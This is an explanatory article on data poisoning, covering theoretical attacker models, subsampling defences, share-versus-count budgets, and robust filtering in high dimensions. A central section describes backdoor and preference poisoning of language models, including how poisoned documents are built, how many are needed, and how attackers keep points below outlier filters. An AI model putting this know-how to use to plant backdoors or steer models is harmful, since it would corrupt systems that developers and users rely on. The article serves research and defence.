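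How much a defender loses by wrongly assuming that an attacker can only add points depends on the task. In one task, the defender estimates an unknown distribution from samples, given a list of candidate distributions. According to *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024), any list that is learnable from clean data is also learnable when a sample-oblivious attacker adds points, but some of these lists are not learnable when such an attacker deletes points. An attacker who only adds points leaves a genuine sample in the data, while one who deletes them can remove those needed to distinguish two candidates.

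In classification, an added point can also reveal the attacker. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare malicious noise with strong contamination. They treat malicious noise as a form of adding, because clean points disappear at random and the attacker can't choose to remove the useful ones.

In one constructed learning problem, some of the labels repeat an encoded secret key many times, and nobody can efficiently predict the other labels without that key. An attacker who adds examples with false labels can't remove the true ones, so the same input appears with both labels. The learner can then tell that someone tampered with that bit of the key, but not what the correct bit is. An attacker who replaces examples can flip the bit without leaving a contradiction. The encoding lets a learner recover the key when many bits are missing,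 but not when a much smaller number are wrong.

The resulting gap can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, there is a problem of this kind that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm gets even 51% accuracy under strong contamination at rate η/r. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

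This problem is artificial, and the gap depends on the algorithm knowing the input distribution in advance. If an algorithm has to work for every input distribution, tolerance of malicious noise carries over to strong contamination at the same rate, with somewhat larger error, because deleting points has the same effect as changing the input distribution. The gap also disappears if computing time is unlimited.

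For many ordinary algorithms, letting the attacker replace examples instead of only adding them lowers the tolerable corruption rate by at most about a factor of two. Their output doesn't change when someone adds the same input twice, once with each label. An attacker who can only add can therefore imitate a replacement by adding two points, one that cancels the true example and one that takes its place. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm of this type that withstands malicious noise at rate η can be turned into one that withstands strong contamination at any rate below η/2.

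A factor of two also appears in the simpler task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, compare sample-oblivious attackers and show that, up to a constant factor, withstanding replacement at rate η takes no more data than withstanding addition at rate 2η. But for some pairs of distributions, even a tiny relative increase in η raises the amount of data required by a polynomial factor. In other cases, a standard test set up for a slightly lower rate than the true one fails completely. A defender should therefore have a firm reason for ruling out replacement, such as stored copies or hashes.

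### One framework for all the models

Blanc and Valiant describe all these attackers with a cost function ρ(x, y), the price of turning a data point x into y. Leaving a point alone costs nothing, and a forbidden change has infinite cost. A sample-adaptive attacker who turns the clean points S₁, …, Sₙ into S′₁, …, S′ₙ has to keep the average cost at or below 1:

(1/n) · [ρ(S₁, S′₁) + … + ρ(Sₙ, S′ₙ)] ≤ 1

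The table gives three of the models in this form. Deletion needs a blank value, ∅, to stand for a missing point, so deleting x means turning it into ∅.

| Change to a point | Strong contamination | Label-only noise | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New label, same input | 1/η | 1/η | ∞ |
| New input | 1/η | ∞ | ∞ |
| Replace with ∅ | ∞ | ∞ | 1/η |

If each change counts as 1/η toward a budget that averages 1 per point, the attacker can make exactly the intended number of changes. With 1,000 points and η = 3%, each change counts as about 33.3, so 30 changes use the whole budget of 1,000.

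Additive poisoning uses blanks in the opposite way. A share η of the sample starts out as ∅, and the attacker can fill those slots freely but can't change anything else. The same method can describe an attacker who buys expired domains. This attacker can freely change any picture whose address is on a domain they own, but can't change captions or other pictures. The size of the attack then depends on how much of the dataset those domains supply.

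The sample-oblivious attacker has the same cost function but corrupts the distribution instead of the sample. It picks a new distribution D′ such that draws from D can be paired with draws from D′ at an average cost of at most 1. For strong contamination, this means the paired draws differ with probability at most η, so D′ is within total variation distance η of D. The defender then receives independent draws from D′.

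With the same prices for both attackers, the only difference left between them is whether they see the sample.

### How subsampling removes the advantage

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) proved that seeing the sample doesn't make an additive poisoning attacker fundamentally stronger, up to a polynomial increase in data. Huber contamination, malicious noise and sample-adaptive additive poisoning are therefore equivalent up to that increase. The paper also proves that seeing the sample gives no such advantage under any of the standard kinds of corruption if the algorithm uses the data only through estimated averages, and conjectures that this holds for every algorithm and every reasonable kind of corruption. Blanc and Valiant proved the conjecture for any cost function, provided that each point has finitely many possible replacements.

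An algorithm generally has to change to get this protection. Blanc, Lange and colleagues describe an algorithm that counts the heads in a long series of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the number is divisible by 100. It answers "yes" about 1% of the time, and a sample-oblivious attacker can barely change that rate, but an attacker who sees the flips can force a "yes" by changing at most 50 of them.

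The remedy is subsampling. The defender collects m points, the attacker corrupts some of them, and the defender then runs the original algorithm on n points picked at random. In the coin example, the defender could pick a million flips from a much larger pool. The number of heads would then vary by hundreds from one random sample to the next, so an attacker with a small budget could no longer control whether that number is divisible by 100.

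Subsampling leaves the average share of bad points unchanged, but it stops the attacker from tailoring those points to the exact sample the algorithm uses. The original algorithm must therefore already withstand the sample-oblivious attacker.

By Blanc and Valiant's theorem, subsampling works for every algorithm if the defender collects

m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

points, where

- n is the number of points the original algorithm uses;
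- d, the degree of the cost function, is the largest number of values that any single point can end up with, including its original one, and is at least 2;
- ε is the allowed gap between the two attackers' chances of success (and has nothing to do with the attacker's share, which is η);
- O( ) hides a constant factor.

To see what ε means, suppose a sample-oblivious attacker has at most a 2% chance of pushing a model's error above 10%. After subsampling, a sample-adaptive attacker has at most a 2% + ε chance of doing so. The same guarantee applies to any other yes-or-no question about the algorithm's output.

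Deletion has degree 2, because each point either stays or goes. Label-only noise with two labels also has degree 2. Under strong contamination, d is the number of possible data points, which is 2⁷⁸⁴ for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, leaving labels aside. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 543, but the bound on m is still more than 600,000 times as large as with d = 2.

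#### Why the proof works

An attacker can still coordinate the corrupted points in ways that survive subsampling. Blanc and Valiant illustrate this with fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and an attacker who can change half of them. The attacker sets every flip to the more common value. Any two flips the defender picks will then match, half the time as two 0s and half the time as two 1s. Independent draws from a single distribution can't produce this pattern.

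But a sample-oblivious attacker can reproduce it by tossing a coin in advance to choose either "always 0" or "always 1" as the corrupted distribution. Tossing a coin doesn't make this attacker stronger, because the average damage over several choices can't exceed the damage from the most damaging one. So the attacker who saw the sample had no advantage.

The general proof shows that something similar is always possible. It works by revealing k of the corrupted points, after which the rest of a random subsample behaves almost like independent draws from one distribution, because the revealed points account for most of the coordination. This requires k to be around n² ln d / ε². Each set of revealed points must also correspond to a corruption that a sample-oblivious attacker is allowed to make, and revealing too much of the sample would break this correspondence. Keeping this second error small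 requires m to be around n² k ln d / ε², which becomes n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴ after substituting for k.

### Where the extra data is unavoidable

Blanc and Valiant don't show that n⁴ is necessary, and a particular task may need much less. But some increase is unavoidable, and their simplest example shows why. Suppose a defender wants to estimate how many different items are in a collection of up to a million, each equally likely to turn up, and the attacker can delete half the data. Repeats are informative, because they appear sooner in a small collection. Against a sample-oblivious attacker, something on the order of 1,000 draws is enough, by the same reasoning as in the birthday paradox. A sample-adaptive attacker can look through the sample and delete the repeats, and the defender then needs on the order of a million draws. (Both figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.)

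Attackers who can only add points also gain from seeing the data. In Gaussian mean testing, the defender decides whether points come from a standard bell-shaped distribution centred on zero or from one whose centre is at least some distance away. Canonne and colleagues found that, for suitable settings, a test that needs n points against a sample-oblivious attacker needs about n^(4/3) against a sample-adaptive one. If n is a million, that's about 100 million. They also show that when the number of dimensions is very large compared with the other quantities, the difference is roughly a factor of 1/η, where η is the fraction of the data corrupted, so with 1% corrupted the defender would need about 100 times as much data.

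Two of their other findings make this gap less worrying. The gap doesn't exist for the related task of estimating the mean, and in testing it seems to exist only for algorithms that are too slow to use. Canonne and colleagues found strong evidence that efficient algorithms need the larger amount of data even against an attacker who can't see the sample.

On infinite domains, extra data may never be enough. After Blanc and Valiant's theorem first appeared, Lechner, Bie and Kamath's *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) constructed a family of distributions that a defender can learn when a sample-oblivious attacker adds points but not when a sample-adaptive attacker does. Roughly, the adaptive attacker runs a deletion attack in reverse. If deleting points can make a sample from one distribution look like a sample from another, then adding the right points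 can make a sample from the second look like one from the first.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound on m grows with ln d, and here d is infinite. It is unlikely to affect real systems directly. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived, and computers store each data point in a finite number of bits, so d is finite in practice. But their result shows that the amount of data required must depend on the size of the domain in some way, at least for additive poisoning.

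### Whether to hide the dataset

Blanc and Valiant point out that their theorem also shows that a defender gains little by keeping training data secret, since a defender with public data can get nearly the same protection by subsampling.

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) argue for keeping training data secret. They studied Lasso, a form of linear regression that selects the few features that matter by giving most of the others a weight of zero. The attacker tries to make Lasso select an irrelevant feature. When there are many features, a few irrelevant ones usually come close to being selected by chance, and an attacker who hasn't seen the data has to guess which.

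They tested this on artificial data with 300 examples and 500,000 features. Every attacker used the same kind of poisoned example, but those who had seen none of the data needed far more of these examples on average than those who had seen all of it. In two medical datasets with thousands of genes as features, even an attacker who had seen half the data couldn't identify the most vulnerable gene. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack improved faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

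Deng and colleagues argue that this kind of secrecy is acceptable by the standards of computer security. The attacker can know the algorithm and the data distribution. Only the randomly drawn examples are secret, much like the random key in a cryptographic system.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues reply that Lasso would also withstand the attacker who sees everything if it ran on a random subsample. Both sides are right, but about different defenders. One of the medical datasets covers only 187 smokers, and its owners don't have a vastly larger pool of patients to subsample from. Secrecy helps them more than it helps a company that trains on public web pages, because an attacker can read those pages too.

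Even very large datasets are small compared with the pool sizes in the general bound. For label-only noise with two labels (d = 2) and a gap of ε = 0.1, ignoring the hidden constant, an algorithm that uses 1,000 examples would need a pool of about 5 × 10¹⁵, roughly 12 million times the size of LAION-400M. A pool the size of LAION-400M would be enough for an algorithm that uses 17 examples.

These figures come from a worst-case bound over all algorithms and all attacks, so they don't show that subsampling fails at realistic sizes. Blanc and Valiant recommend trying it even when the right attack model is unclear. But subsampling discards most of the data, and modern models generally need a lot of data to be accurate. The equivalence is therefore a good reason not to rely on secrecy when data is plentiful, but it gives little support for assuming that an existing system trained on all available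 data is safe from an attacker who has seen that data.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker's share stays the same as the dataset grows. An attacker with 3% of 10,000 examples controls 300, but would need 30 million to keep the same share of a billion. If the attacker can't produce that many, collecting more data helps the defender even without subsampling, as long as the damage depends on the share of bad examples rather than their number.

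## How much data the attacker controls: a share or a fixed number

An attacker's budget can be a share η of the dataset, as in the formal corruption models, or a fixed number of examples, k. For any one dataset of n examples, the two are equivalent, because η = k/n. But if k stays fixed as n grows, the share shrinks towards zero.

The choice between a share and a fixed number matters most for language models, because developers train bigger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla-optimal training, uses about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% is about 7,100 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and about 155,000 for one with 13 billion. Large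 models are therefore harder to poison if attacks need a fixed share of the data, but easier if attacks need a fixed number of documents, because a bigger crawl offers more places to plant the same few documents.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of these eight setups three times each with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents.

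The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of an extract from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long string of random tokens. To score the attack, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

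The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. The table shows what share of the training data 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) make up for each Chinchilla-optimal model, and how many documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
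|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

This is strong evidence against a fixed share for this kind of attack, but weaker evidence for an exact constant. The experiments tested only three budgets, so the threshold lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents and could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest undetected. Under a fixed share, it would have risen more than twentyfold. The models also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

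Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the text help separate these effects, because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them. Souly and colleagues still leave open the possibility that there is slight dilution and that model size makes up for it.

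### What changes the number

Souly and colleagues then tested whether other factors mattered, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed about the same number whether it started a quarter of the way through training, halfway or almost at the end, provided the learning rate (the size of each update to the model) stayed the same.

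The attack did need more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples a model processes before it is updated. In the test of different starting points, where every example in a poisoned batch was poisoned, the attack took four batches, or about 4,100 examples. This is probably because the attack requires a certain number of separate updates that include some poison, so filling whole batches wastes examples. A real attacker's documents would normally be scattered across batches, so this effect matters more for interpreting experiments than for actual attacks.

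The timing of the poison can matter much more. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, pretrained two types of 300-million-parameter model on protein sequences. When poison made up a steady 1% of the data, the backdoor took hold after about 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned examples. When the poison built up gradually to 0.1%, 200 to 1,000 were enough. These results are evidence against any universal number like 250, and stronger evidence against a fixed share, because the attack with the smaller share needed fewer examples. Koilakos and colleagues suggest that the gradual schedule worked better partly because the model had already trained for longer when most of the poison arrived. The Pythia result doesn't contradict this, since even its earliest checkpoint was a quarter of the way through training.

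The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

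The learning rate made a bigger difference than the size of the dataset. With the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20. The number an attacker needs therefore depends on the training setup, which the attacker usually doesn't know.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

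Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the same success rate as n grows, k has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. This growth is extremely slow: increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises k by about five. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so extending this one to datasets thousands of times larger would be unwise.

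Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start, 100,000 later clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors from their 72 pretraining runs would survive the full fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through, so 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, but it may not last until the model reaches users.

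### An attack that followed the share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a different kind of attack. They told one model to love a target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. A second model fine-tuned on the remaining answers still became much more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion. The attack has no trigger, so it changes what the model says to everyone.

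The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The poisoned share was 40% in both cases. If the number of poisoned answers had been decisive, 4,000 should have had more effect than 2,000.

This is much weaker evidence than the 72 pretraining runs. The comparison only doubles the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues varied theirs twentyfold or more. It also covers only one target and one family of models, with poisoned shares far larger than most attackers could achieve. The choice of prompts mattered a great deal too, and neither the share nor the number of poisoned examples captures that effect. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts made the model name the target more than half the time, but with 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts the figure stayed below 20%.

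Still, both results could plausibly be right. Ordinary training data contains nothing about a made-up trigger, so adding more of it does little to stop a model from learning what the trigger means. But it does contain many examples of how to answer ordinary questions, and these counteract an attack that tries to change the model's general behaviour.

### Clean data that pushes back

As a toy calculation, let s be the strength of the attacker's behaviour in a model. Suppose each poisoned example raises s by an amount a, and each clean example shrinks s by a small fraction c.

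- If clean data has no effect on the behaviour, c is zero, and k poisoned examples give s = a·k. Only the number matters, along with a, which is larger when the learning rate is higher.
- If clean data pushes back, s rises until the gains and losses balance, at ηa = (1 − η)cs. This gives s = (a/c) · η/(1 − η), so only the share matters.

When c is tiny but not zero, the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples in small datasets, and on their share once the model has seen many more than 1/c clean examples. Backdoors fade under clean training, so c probably isn't zero for a trigger either. A fixed number of poisoned documents might then stop working in a large enough dataset. The pretraining runs showed no sign of this up to 260 billion tokens, but many current models train on trillions.

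Experiments by Souly and colleagues bear on this explanation. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers, which contradict the behavior the attacker had planted. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. In the earlier runs, tens of thousands of additional English questions with English answers had barely affected the attack's success. The comparison isn't perfect, because the contradicting examples came after the poison instead of being mixed in with it, but the difference is very large.

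The Llama experiments don't show what would happen if a developer added thousands of refusals while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. The clean data that grew a hundredfold was all harmless requests. The clean examples closest to the poison were harmful requests that the model refused, and there was always one of these for each poisoned example.

A theory of general damage fits the explanation too. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with varying amounts of random poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share:

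Δ ≈ C · η^a

Both C and the exponent a changed with model size and during training. They also proved that, under standard smoothness conditions, a small share η moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to η and does damage proportional to η². The proof assumes that any change to the parameters raises the loss on clean data. A backdoor can violate this assumption, because a change that only affects inputs with the trigger doesn't raise the loss on clean text. However, Halder and colleagues compared models trained on the same amount of data, so the number of poisoned tokens rose in proportion to the share, and their measurements can't separate the effects of the two.

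In theory, an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned examples needs a stronger trigger as the dataset grows, but how much stronger depends on the model. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) measured a trigger's strength by how far it moves an input, and calculated the strength an attack needs to succeed when a share η of the training data is poisoned. The required strength grows as η^(−1/2) in a linear model, but only as η^(−1/4) in a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do. If the dataset grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger has to be about 4.5 times stronger in the linear model but only about 2.1 times stronger in the other.

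In this theory the share still matters, though less than one might expect. But the theory covers a single artificial neuron whose inputs are random noise, and clean inputs always resemble the trigger a little by chance. Ordinary web text, by contrast, may never contain a made-up trigger phrase. In the theory's terms, such a phrase is like an extremely strong trigger, which would work even at a tiny share.

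The most direct test would be to run the same attack with and without a trigger while varying the amount of clean data. Draganov and colleagues built both versions of their attack; in the triggered one, the model favours Catholicism only when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. But they tried the triggered version with only one mixture, 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000.

### A narrow topic can work like a trigger

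The explanation depends on whether the clean data contains much about the behaviour the attacker wants to change, rather than on whether the attack uses a trigger. Clean data may therefore do as little to counteract an attack on a narrow topic as it does to counteract one with a trigger. The training experiments by Graf and colleagues, who studied poison in comment sections, make it possible to check this.

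They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. The poison, short texts that favoured one brand over another (such as Boeing over Airbus), made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence praising the attacker's brand than to the same sentence with the brands swapped. Models trained without the poison did this 52% to 55% of the time.

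At the highest rate, 0.1%, poison raised this figure by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size, which is consistent with the share determining the effect. At 0.001%, however, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share the largest model's training data contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest's. The table instead compares models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens but at shares that differ by a factor of ten.

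| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65M at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709M at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150M at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65M at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709M at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150M at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01%: +18.7 |

In three of the four rows, a tenfold smaller share made little difference. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect much better than the share does, although this attack has no trigger. At the highest rate, the effect had probably just levelled off. The comparison uses existing runs that weren't designed to answer this question, and model size varies along with the share. But the result fits the idea that an attacker needs only a fixed amount of text when the rest of the dataset rarely discusses the subject.

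These effects shrank after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the effect fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the 65-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Poison without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", which is harder to filter out, no longer had any effect in the largest model. The instruction data contained no poison, and nothing suggests that it mentioned the brands. An attacker who wants to influence the public needs the effect to survive instruction tuning, so the figures for the base models overstate the threat. But 1.3 billion parameters is small for a current model, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

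The length of the poisoned texts also matters. Graf and colleagues assumed that a commenter would need 250 poisoned documents, but the 250 documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in Graf and colleagues' study were perhaps 50 tokens long. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need over 30 times as many comments. Neither team tested 250 texts that short.

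### What learning theory can guarantee

The evidence so far is about attacks that researchers have tried. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, instead asked how much data a learner needs to be safe from every attack of a certain kind. Their attacker picks one test input and adds up to t training examples to get it misclassified. All of the added examples have correct labels. The attackable rate is the share of test inputs for which such an attack exists. To keep this rate below ε, a learner needs about

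m ≈ d·t/ε

clean examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. For some sets of classifiers, no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer.

The amount of data needed therefore grows almost linearly with the number of poisoned points. With d = 10 and a target of 1%, the formula gives about 250,000 clean examples for t = 250 and 500,000 for t = 500. Rearranging the formula gives an attackable rate of about d·t/m, which is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples (t/m) multiplied by the flexibility of the model (d). In this worst case, collecting more data makes a defender safer from an attacker with a fixed number of points.

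That doesn't conflict with the 250-document result, because the formula gives only a very weak guarantee for a large neural network. Such a network's VC dimension is typically at least roughly equal to its number of parameters, so the guarantee would require more clean data than anyone has, even with only one poisoned example. The analysis also assumes that some classifier in the set labels everything correctly.

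For some problems the attacker's budget doesn't matter. Blum and colleagues describe a learner that has to find an interval on a line, with positive points inside and negative points outside. Suppose every point is in fact negative. One algorithm picks the longest interval that contains no known negative points and labels it positive. An attacker can get almost any point misclassified by adding correctly labelled negative points elsewhere until the gap around the target is the longest. Another algorithm picks the shortest interval that contains all the known positive points. However many correctly labelled examples the attacker adds, they can't make this algorithm misclassify anything it would otherwise have got right.

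### Which budgets are realistic

Whether an attacker's share stays the same as the dataset grows depends largely on what the attacker has to spend time or money on. Someone who posts comments spends time or money on each one, so it is natural to limit them to a fixed number. Someone who controls a source of data gets a share of everything collected from then on. If a fifth of a factory's sensors are compromised and all the sensors report equally often, a fifth of the readings will be bad whether they are collected for a day or a year.

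Sensors are the best argument for taking seriously an attacker who controls a large share of the data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, point out that industrial sensors and connected devices often come from only a few suppliers. Many of these devices have the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can break into one can break into many more with almost no extra effort. The attacker then has good reason to change many readings slightly instead of a few readings a lot, because small changes are harder to notice.

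This argument is about costs, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues don't document a real attack at that scale. But it matters because most of the regression defences they discuss need the defender to specify what fraction of the data is poisoned, and a wrong guess can make the model worse even when nobody has attacked it. In their experiments with the most aggressive attacks, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and did harm above that.

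Tiny shares are more realistic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. Each device computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a central server. If ten million phones take part, an attacker with 1,000 of them controls 0.01%, and reaching 20% would take two million phones. Assuming that an attacker controls 20% is hard to justify there, unless the attacker can easily register fake devices or exploit a flaw that millions of phones share. In federated learning among ten hospitals, however, one dishonest hospital already makes up a tenth of the participants.

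## Do poisoned points have to be outliers?

Poisoned points don't have to be outliers in data with thousands of features, because a group of points can do a lot of damage together even though none of them looks unusual on its own. Many defences assume that an attacker who controls only 3% of a dataset must make those points extreme to have much effect, so a defender who throws out extreme points is fairly safe. That assumption is right for an average of one-dimensional data but much weaker when there are thousands of features.

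### One dimension

Suppose an attacker supplies a share η of the numbers in a dataset. Let μ be the mean of the clean numbers and p the mean of the attacker's numbers. The mean of the whole dataset is (1 − η)μ + ηp, so the attacker has moved it by

(1 − η)μ + ηp − μ = η(p − μ)

If the defender discards every number more than r away from μ, then p can't be more than r away from μ either. The attacker can therefore move the mean by at most ηr, the share times the radius. (This ignores the few clean numbers that the defender also discards.)

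For example, suppose the clean numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the defender keeps every number, an attacker who sets one in a thousand to 10,000 can move the mean by 10. To move the mean by one standard deviation, an attacker with 3% of the data needs numbers that average 33 standard deviations from the clean mean, and fewer than one in a million clean numbers are more than 5 away. A defender who discards everything more than 4 away loses almost no clean data and limits that attacker to a shift of 0.12.

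The defender also needs to measure distance from a centre that the attacker can't move far. The median works well because it moves by at most about 0.04 standard deviations, however far out the attacker puts its 3%. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, notes that no method can do better than an error proportional to the poisoned fraction η, so the median essentially solves the problem in one dimension. In that setting, poisoned points have to be outliers to do serious damage, and outliers are easy to remove.

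### Ten thousand dimensions

Suppose each data point has 10,000 features, and each feature of a clean point is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of a clean point is the sum of 10,000 squared draws that average 1 each, so a typical clean point has a length of about √10,000 = 100. Nearly all clean points are at a distance between 97 and 103 from their mean, which is at the origin.

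A filter on length therefore needs a radius of about 103, which raises the limit ηr from 0.12 to about 3.1. An attacker can nearly reach this limit by placing 3% of the dataset at the point (1, 1, …, 1), which shifts the mean by 3. This point passes the filter because its length is exactly 100, and each of its features is only one standard deviation above average. By comparison, the mean of a million clean points is typically off by only about 0.1.

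Using the median of each feature separately is worse than using the plain mean. Each median moves by only about 0.04, but over 10,000 features these errors combine into a distance of 3.9.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that a defender in high dimensions can't pick out the harmful points one at a time. But the defender doesn't have to find every poisoned point. Suppose an attacker scatters 30,000 points of length 100 in random directions among a million. Each looks like a clean point, but together they mostly cancel out and shift the mean by only about 0.02. To do serious damage, the points have to shift the mean in roughly the same direction.

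That gives the defender something to look for, because points that pull together raise the variance in that direction. Clean data in this example has a variance of 1 in every direction. With 3% of the points at distance 100 along one direction, the variance there becomes

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.97 × 100² ≈ 292

The first term is the spread of the clean points, and the second comes from the gap between the clean and poisoned points. More generally, poisoning a share η of the data to move the mean by δ adds roughly δ²/η to the variance, so a small share can't cause a large shift without a very visible increase in variance.

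### Filtering by variance

It took statisticians decades to turn this into a usable method. According to Kamath, as the number of dimensions grew, every method before 2016 had either exponentially growing running time or growing error. Tukey's median, a point that is central from every direction, avoids the growing error but is NP-hard to compute. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), by Kamath, Diakonikolas, Kane and three colleagues, presented a fast method whose error doesn't depend on the dimension.

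One version of the method is a filter that works like this:

1. Compute the mean of the data and its covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together.
2. Find the direction in which the data varies most (the top eigenvector of the matrix).
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a bell curve allows, discard those points, and go back to step 1.

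In the example, the filter finds the direction with variance 292. In that direction, nearly all the clean points lie within about 4 of their centre and the poisoned points lie at 100, so a single round removes all the poisoned points. In harder cases the filter also discards some clean points, but Diakonikolas and Kane show that a defender can set it up to remove more poisoned points than clean ones.

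An attacker who knows about the filter has to place the poisoned points much closer. In the version from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the filter stops once the variance in every direction is within about η ln(1/η) of 1, or about 0.105 for η = 3%. Poisoned points at distance t along one direction add about ηt² to the variance, so the attacker can place them at a distance of about 1.9, well inside the range of ordinary clean points, and shift the mean by about 0.06 instead of 3. The figures with the filter ignore constant factors.

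This is the strongest support for the idea that harmful points have to stand out, but they only have to do so as a group, along some direction that the defender can compute.

But this result depends on the defender knowing a lot about the clean data. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the remaining error grows to about √η, or 0.17 in the example. Clean data that meets this condition can have 3% of its points nearly 6 standard deviations from the mean, and no defender can tell whether such points are genuine. The filter also needs on the order of d/η² points for d features, or about 11 million in the example.

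For real photographs or emails, a defender usually doesn't know what variance to expect. Some directions naturally vary far more than others, so a variance of 292 might be normal. Kamath describes a way to estimate an unknown covariance from poisoned data, but it assumes the clean data follows a multidimensional bell curve, and the amount of data it needs grows with the square of the number of features.

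### Feasible sets

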